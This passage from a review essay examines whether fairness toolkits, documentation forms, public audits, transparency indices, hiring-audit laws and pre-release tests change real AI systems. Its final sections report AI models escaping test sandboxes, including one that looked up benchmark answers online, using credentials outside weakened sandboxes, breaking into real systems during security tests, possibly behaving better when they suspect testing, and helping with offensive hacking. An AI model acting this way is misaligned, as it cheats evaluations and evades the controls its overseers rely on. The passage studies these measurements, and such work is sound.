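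Experience also seems to help, since the more experienced data scientists in the survey were less inclined to deploy the model based on nonsensical plots. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and found that curiosity drove novices' use of such tools, while efficiency and caution drove experts' use.

### Filling in forms and adapting them

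People can fill in a form without thinking about why each question is there. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company before and after asking them to answer all 51 datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with.

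Participants' existing records were scattered across wikis, slides, emails and code. Many thought the code was the best documentation because it was always up to date. Code can show that a team removed records with missing ages, but usually not whether the people described had agreed to have their data collected. Participants cared most about whether the company had approved a dataset for use, and thought less about whether anyone should use it or what might go wrong. They did not connect the questions with responsible AI, although several asked about consent, privacy and demographic groups. When they didn't know an answer, they typically did not ask a colleague.

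The practitioners also wanted software to fill in as much as possible. Heger and colleagues note that this would conflict with the aim of making people reflect, as Gebru and colleagues had warned.

Heger and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was not a fair test of datasheets. Participants got every question at once in a 15-page document, without the advice on when to answer each one. Ten also chose data that arrived continuously, which datasheets were not designed for. But the results are relevant to Boyd's experiment, in which engineers with a datasheet noticed ethical problems sooner. Boyd had written that datasheet for the experiment. One written by a hurried team that saw no connection with ethics would probably help its readers less.

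One team in the study had already started keeping its own record of where data came from, after finding that it couldn't use a dataset that had no such record. People may document data more willingly when missing documentation has caused them problems.

Teams can also rewrite a form to suit their work. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how data scientists and product managers changed the items on a fairness checklist and built them into their existing routines and software. They did this because general-purpose checklists often lack the detail a team needs. In the hiring example, a vague instruction to consider affected groups could become a rule that a named data scientist compares the results for women over 45 before every release.

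Rewriting a checklist also lets a team remove whatever is inconvenient. A team could change the same instruction to "confirm that the model does not use sex", a check the biased model would pass. A company that lets teams adapt a checklist would be wise to have someone outside the team approve the changes.

### Why people say they adopt toolkits

Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, surveyed 181 software practitioners in 15 countries about what leads them to use fairness toolkits. Respondents rated factors such as how useful and easy to use they expected a toolkit to be, what their colleagues thought, how much support their organisation gave, and whether using toolkits was a habit. The survey used a single question to measure how often they used toolkits.

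Expected usefulness was the best predictor of whether people intended to use a toolkit. Other factors being equal, people who were one standard deviation above average in expected usefulness tended to be 0.465 standard deviations higher in intention. Ease of use and colleagues' opinions had no clear effect. A vendor might therefore persuade more developers by showing that a toolkit finds real faults than by making it easier to use.

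Habit was the best predictor of actual toolkit use. The paper reports a coefficient of 0.543, but its standard deviation and test statistic imply about 0.45, so two digits are probably transposed. The finding is nearly circular, because anyone who uses a toolkit out of habit is by definition using it, and it does not explain how the habit began.

Organisational support had no statistically significant effect on use, which seems to contradict the many interview studies that treat it as essential. However, the estimate was 0.091, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.2, so a modest effect is quite possible. Voria and colleagues also gave priority to people who already knew about fairness toolkits, so developers whose employers had never supported such work may have been less likely to qualify. Deng and colleagues, apparently citing this survey, write that fairness testing has become habitual,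 especially where organisations support it, but the survey supports only the claim about habit.

Only 14% of the respondents were data analysts, data engineers or data scientists, the people most likely to run a toolkit themselves. The results may reflect general attitudes in the software industry as much as the decisions of those who build models.

### Which mistakes come from the instrument

Some of these mistakes are specific to software or to forms, and others come from the workplace.

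| Source | What people do | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Run every metric, copy an unsuitable example, recode the problem, or trust a chart they can't read | Guidance inside the tool, training, and review by an experienced colleague |
| Forms | Give the easiest true answer, miss the point of a question, or adapt the form until it asks little | Questions that require evidence, and approval of changes by someone outside the team |
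| Deadlines and incentives | Test too late, do only a superficial check, or leave a known fault in place | Time in the schedule, and someone with authority to delay a release |

Code-based and procedural instruments can both become boxes to tick. A participant in the study by Balayn and colleagues, talking about software, said that fairness was "just a small checkbox" for many companies. Practitioners in other studies described documentation similarly. Since this happens with such different instruments, the main cause probably lies in the workplace.

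Suppose a manager's bonus depends on launching the hiring model on 1 March, and a test on 26 February shows that the model fails to select half the suitable older women. Correcting the fault would take three weeks, so the manager would lose the bonus by waiting for the fix. Testing in January would help, as would a rule that gives the launch decision to someone with no bonus at stake. A clearer chart or a better-worded question would not change the manager's incentive to launch on time.

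Better instruments still matter when teams are short of time. Deng and colleagues found many papers that recommend building tests into the software and meetings that teams already use, so that checks take less effort. They also describe gaps that management support alone would not fill. For example, chatbot developers said that standard fairness libraries did not help them check for invented answers, emotional manipulation or an inappropriate tone.

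### Why reported use does not show that systems changed

Public code repositories provide a measure of interest in toolkits that does not depend on interviews. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* reports how many GitHub stars and forks toolkits had in 2022. A star is roughly a bookmark and a fork is a copy of the code, so neither shows that anyone ran the toolkit on a product. Searching public code for programs that load a toolkit would be more informative, but it would count student exercises and miss most company code, which is private.

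Surveys of managers cover companies but rely on what managers know and choose to report. An executive may know that a policy exists but not whether a particular release followed it. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Bughin of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. Respondents broadly agreed that their companies had policies on responsible AI, but the companies struggled to apply published guidelines because these did not correspond to particular stages of development.

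Asking companies whether they use a fairness toolkit has the same weakness as ALTAI's yes-or-no questions. A company that runs a toolkit before every release would give the same answer as a company that ran it once after launch.

A "no" to the question of whether a company uses fairness toolkits can be just as misleading. Three participants in the study by Balayn and colleagues had no experience of fairness work but still compared their model's results across subgroups, because they were good data scientists. A company with many such people might report using no toolkits and still find more faults than one that had installed Fairlearn but did not use it.

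Company records could distinguish these cases if they showed the date of each test, the groups it covered, what the team changed in response, and the model's error rates before and after the change. Researchers would also need records of the faults that teams found but decided not to fix, which companies have the least reason to share.

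## What happens when results are published or required by law

An outsider who publishes a test result can repeat the test later and see whether the product has changed, without relying on the company's records. Publicity and legal duties can also reach the managers who decide when a product launches, whereas a toolkit usually reaches only the developers. Cases where results are published or legally required are therefore some of the best evidence on whether instruments change real systems. But these cases did not arise at random, so other causes could explain much of what followed.

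### Naming companies in a public audit

Gender Shades, an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that classify people in photographs as men or women. The programs were from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose program is called Face++. The audit used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, nearly half of whom had darker skin. When tested in May 2017, all three programs misclassified very few lighter-skinned men but many darker-skinned women.

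The auditors sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered.

| | Named in the original audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 | Errors on everyone, 2017 | Same, 2018 |
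|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, and the other two companies released theirs within 190 days. IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates. The timing and the mentions are good evidence that the audit at least sped up the improvements.

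The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody tested their products in 2017, so they may also have improved. For example, Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women could have fallen from 45% to 31% without any pressure from the audit. The figures do show that in 2018 the unnamed companies performed about as badly as the named ones had before the audit.

The main alternative explanation is general progress in image recognition. Errors fell especially sharply for darker-skinned women, but general progress could also have produced this pattern, because the programs already made so few mistakes on lighter-skinned men that there was little room to improve. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women halved while its overall rate fell by nearly two-thirds, so these women made up a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

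IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on a copy of the test, but it counted only the cases in which its program was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini counted every guess and got 17.0%.

The audit also covered only gender classification, so a company could fix its gender classifier and still sell a face recognition system that mistakes one Black woman for another. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms, which judge whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

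Companies later withdrew some of the products. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to US police, Amazon initially for a year. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guesses a person's gender. Campaigners and shareholders had cited Gender Shades in their letters to companies and regulators, so the audit probably contributed to the withdrawals, but the protests are a more obvious trigger for those of June 2020.

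### An index of company transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their large AI models. Companies can earn one point on each of 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the size of their model. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), covered ten developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method and results changed over three editions.

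| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | Revised |
| Source of information | Public documents | Reports from the companies | Reports from seven companies; the index team's own research on six |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

The indicators did not change between 2023 and 2024, so the 21-point rise cannot be due to easier questions. The index team began asking companies for reports, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Every company the team scored in both years published something new. This is fairly strong evidence that the index increased disclosure, although the team had no comparison group of similar companies it had not approached.

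More disclosure did not always mean better conduct. Several companies, for example, earned points by stating that they did not use human labour to create training data, which may already have been true.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because both the companies and the indicators changed. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell from about 55 points to 49, a drop of 6 points compared with 17 in the headline average. The five companies that left the index had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22 in 2025.

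Even the 6-point fall partly reflects how companies were scored, not just changes in their conduct. The revised indicators include 12 on how a company acquires its data, which companies disclose little about. Companies that did not submit a report probably also lost points, since their scores depended on what the index team could find. Mistral did not submit one, and its score fell by 37 points.

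Some companies became more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Among the six companies in all three editions, these two scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025.

IBM's score, by contrast, rose to 95 points, the highest in the index's history. The three top scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for this information before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. If so, publishing a ranking mainly puts pressure on companies near the bottom, but xAI and Midjourney scored only 14 even so.

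The index may have had more influence through legislation. According to Wan and colleagues, the EU drew on it for the AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models. Those requirements also make future scores harder to interpret, because a company that discloses more after August 2025 may be responding to the law.

### What New York City makes employers calculate

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before using it. The employer must also post a summary of the results online, and it must tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance.

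The auditor calculates the selection-rate ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores rather than yes-or-no decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

The employer must post these ratios, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum for them and does not require the employer to change the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit also doesn't have to cover age, so it could easily miss the fault in the hypothetical hiring model that rejected half the suitable women aged 45 and over.

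The rules leave many choices to the employer and the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an employer may exclude some historical data, such as a particular period, if it discloses the choice. An employer whose tool performed badly in 2024 could therefore publish a better ratio based on 2025 alone. The auditor decides how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list impact ratios (the law's name for selection-rate ratios) and data reliability among the law's problems. Their company sells software for these audits, so they have experience of the current rules and a commercial interest in better ones.

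### Why a missing audit may be lawful

Few employers appear to have posted an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. An employer that does not use an automated tool has nothing to post. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's. An employer can decide that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several and conclude that the law does not apply.

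Outsiders cannot see how much weight recruiters give to a score, so they cannot tell which employers have to post an audit. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted one. If all 391 used covered tools, 5% had complied, but if just 40 did, including those 18, the figure was 45%. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell from a missing report whether an employer is breaking the law.

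The published ratios are also probably better than the typical ratio. An employer whose tool has a poor ratio has more reason to decide that the law does not apply, or to risk a fine by posting nothing. A better average published ratio in 2026 than in 2024 would therefore be weak evidence that hiring had become fairer. There is also no baseline from before the law, because employers did not have to calculate these ratios then.

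The New York State Comptroller audited the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, and in December 2025 called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the auditors found 17 potential cases that it had missed.

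These 17 are not proven violations, and the 32 companies may not be typical of the city's employers. Still, two public bodies examined the same companies and reached very different results, so the department's figures are a poor measure of compliance. The department also relied heavily on complaints, but applicants often do not know that an employer used a tool and so have no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

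A register of every employer that uses an automated tool, including those that consider themselves exempt, would make the law easier to enforce. Investigators could then check each employer's reasons for claiming an exemption instead of guessing why a web page is missing.

### Restricting a model because of its test results

AI companies sometimes restrict or alter a model because of tests they run before release. The frontier safety frameworks described earlier are meant to produce such decisions. The pressure to act on the results comes partly from the company's own published commitments and partly from governments and customers watching for misuse.

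In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026) links the same family of models to the discovery of 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser.

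The restriction on this class of model lasted about two months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a public model of the same class, Fable 5, on 9 June. Anthropic said that Fable 5 could cause serious damage without safeguards, so the company redirected requests on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, which is the same model with some safeguards removed.

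The test results therefore changed who could use the hacking ability but did not remove it. Anthropic's explanation is plausible because it fits both decisions. But a company may also limit access for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power or the publicity that comes from calling a model too dangerous to release. It is also unclear how much harm the delay prevented, because nobody can observe what attackers would have done with the model in April.

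### Removing hacking data from training

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to reduce the hacking ability itself. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model, released in October 2026, as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. Moonshot noticed that hacking ability grew with this training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the growth to security-related text in its general data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Moonshot removed both before it published the model's weights (the numbers needed to run or modify it).

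Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. On each task in Moonshot's in-house test, each model received a program's source code and a short hint, and had to exploit a recently disclosed flaw to run code of its choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
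| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The scores of 90.5% and 81.0% come from two versions of the same model, which makes this a better comparison than most in this field. But the test is probably very small, because all four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 19, 17 and 18). If there are 21 tasks, the cuts lowered the score by only two tasks, which could easily be chance. A test with several hundred tasks would give a much clearer answer.

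The released model, K3.1 Pro, was far better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot said it aimed only to keep its open model from extending the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from just above DeepSeek's open model to just below it, which fits that aim. The cuts did not make the model harmless, and people who download the weights can train it further on hacking material.

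Moonshot also had reasons to appear cautious. Kimi K3 had drawn criticism in August for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online, and the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

### Fewer misused sandbox escapes

Anthropic measured a much larger change in how its models behave when a sandbox is insecure. In tests with deliberately weakened sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

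These figures probably omit some escapes. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's test, which gives a model a routine task and places something helpful outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misbehaved far less often after doing so. A company that keeps customer records next to an agent's sandbox should therefore not assume the agent will stay inside 97% of the time.

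Anthropic runs Siren on new models before deployment to decide which behaviours to address, so deliberate changes to training are a likely cause of the fall. The low figure for Opus 5.5 suggests that the cause was not unique to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic was also under outside pressure because it had disclosed over the summer that its models had broken into real systems during security tests. However, if developers train a model on scenarios similar to those in the test, its score can improve more than its behaviour in other situations.

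The model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. On a different set of tests, Anthropic found that this suspicion shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how much, or in which direction, the suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

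As a rough calculation, suppose suspicion shaped 35% of Mythos 5's choices in the sandbox test and prevented misuse in all of them. The model would then have misbehaved in 60% of the remaining cases to reach 39% overall. If Mythos 5.2 differed only in that suspicion rose to 43%, its rate would still be about 34%. Its rate would fall to 3.1% only if suspicion determined the outcome in about 95% of cases. That is much more than the 43% in Anthropic's other tests, but Siren's scenarios may be easier to recognise, so suspicion could still explain the drop.

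O'Rahilly and Kaviani provide more direct evidence on what users of these models can do. They tested simple measures, such as telling the model what the sandbox is and which rules apply, and giving it a way to report weaknesses. These measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. The measures did not require a new model, so differences in training cannot explain the improvement.

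### Poor results that did not stop a release

Kimi K3 is the clearest case of a published result that did not delay a release. Moonshot launched the model through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, the AI security institutes of the United Kingdom and the United States tested the model and published the results on 23 July in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits or conduct offensive operations, and that the model helped with both "without pushback".

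*Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot published the weights on schedule, though under a restrictive licence. Such a licence is unlikely to deter criminals, though it may deter companies. Callahan (2026) points out in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’* that people who run the model on their own computers also bypass any filters on Moonshot's service.

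Moonshot could have argued that the result did not justify a delay. K3 was much weaker at hacking than the leading US models, although it was the strongest open model the institutes had tested. Training it to refuse harmful requests might also have achieved little, because users can often remove this training once they have the weights. The assessment may still have influenced the decision to remove hacking data from K3.1 Pro three months later, but Moonshot's stated reason was the growth in ability that it had measured itself.

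A poor result can also change a company's risk estimate without stopping a release. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, although the summer's security incidents had led it to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment. It kept a wider safety margin in Fable's filters against hacking because, it said, the model was more capable. Those filters address misuse by customers and would not necessarily stop a model from misbehaving on its own, which was the risk Anthropic had just revised upwards.
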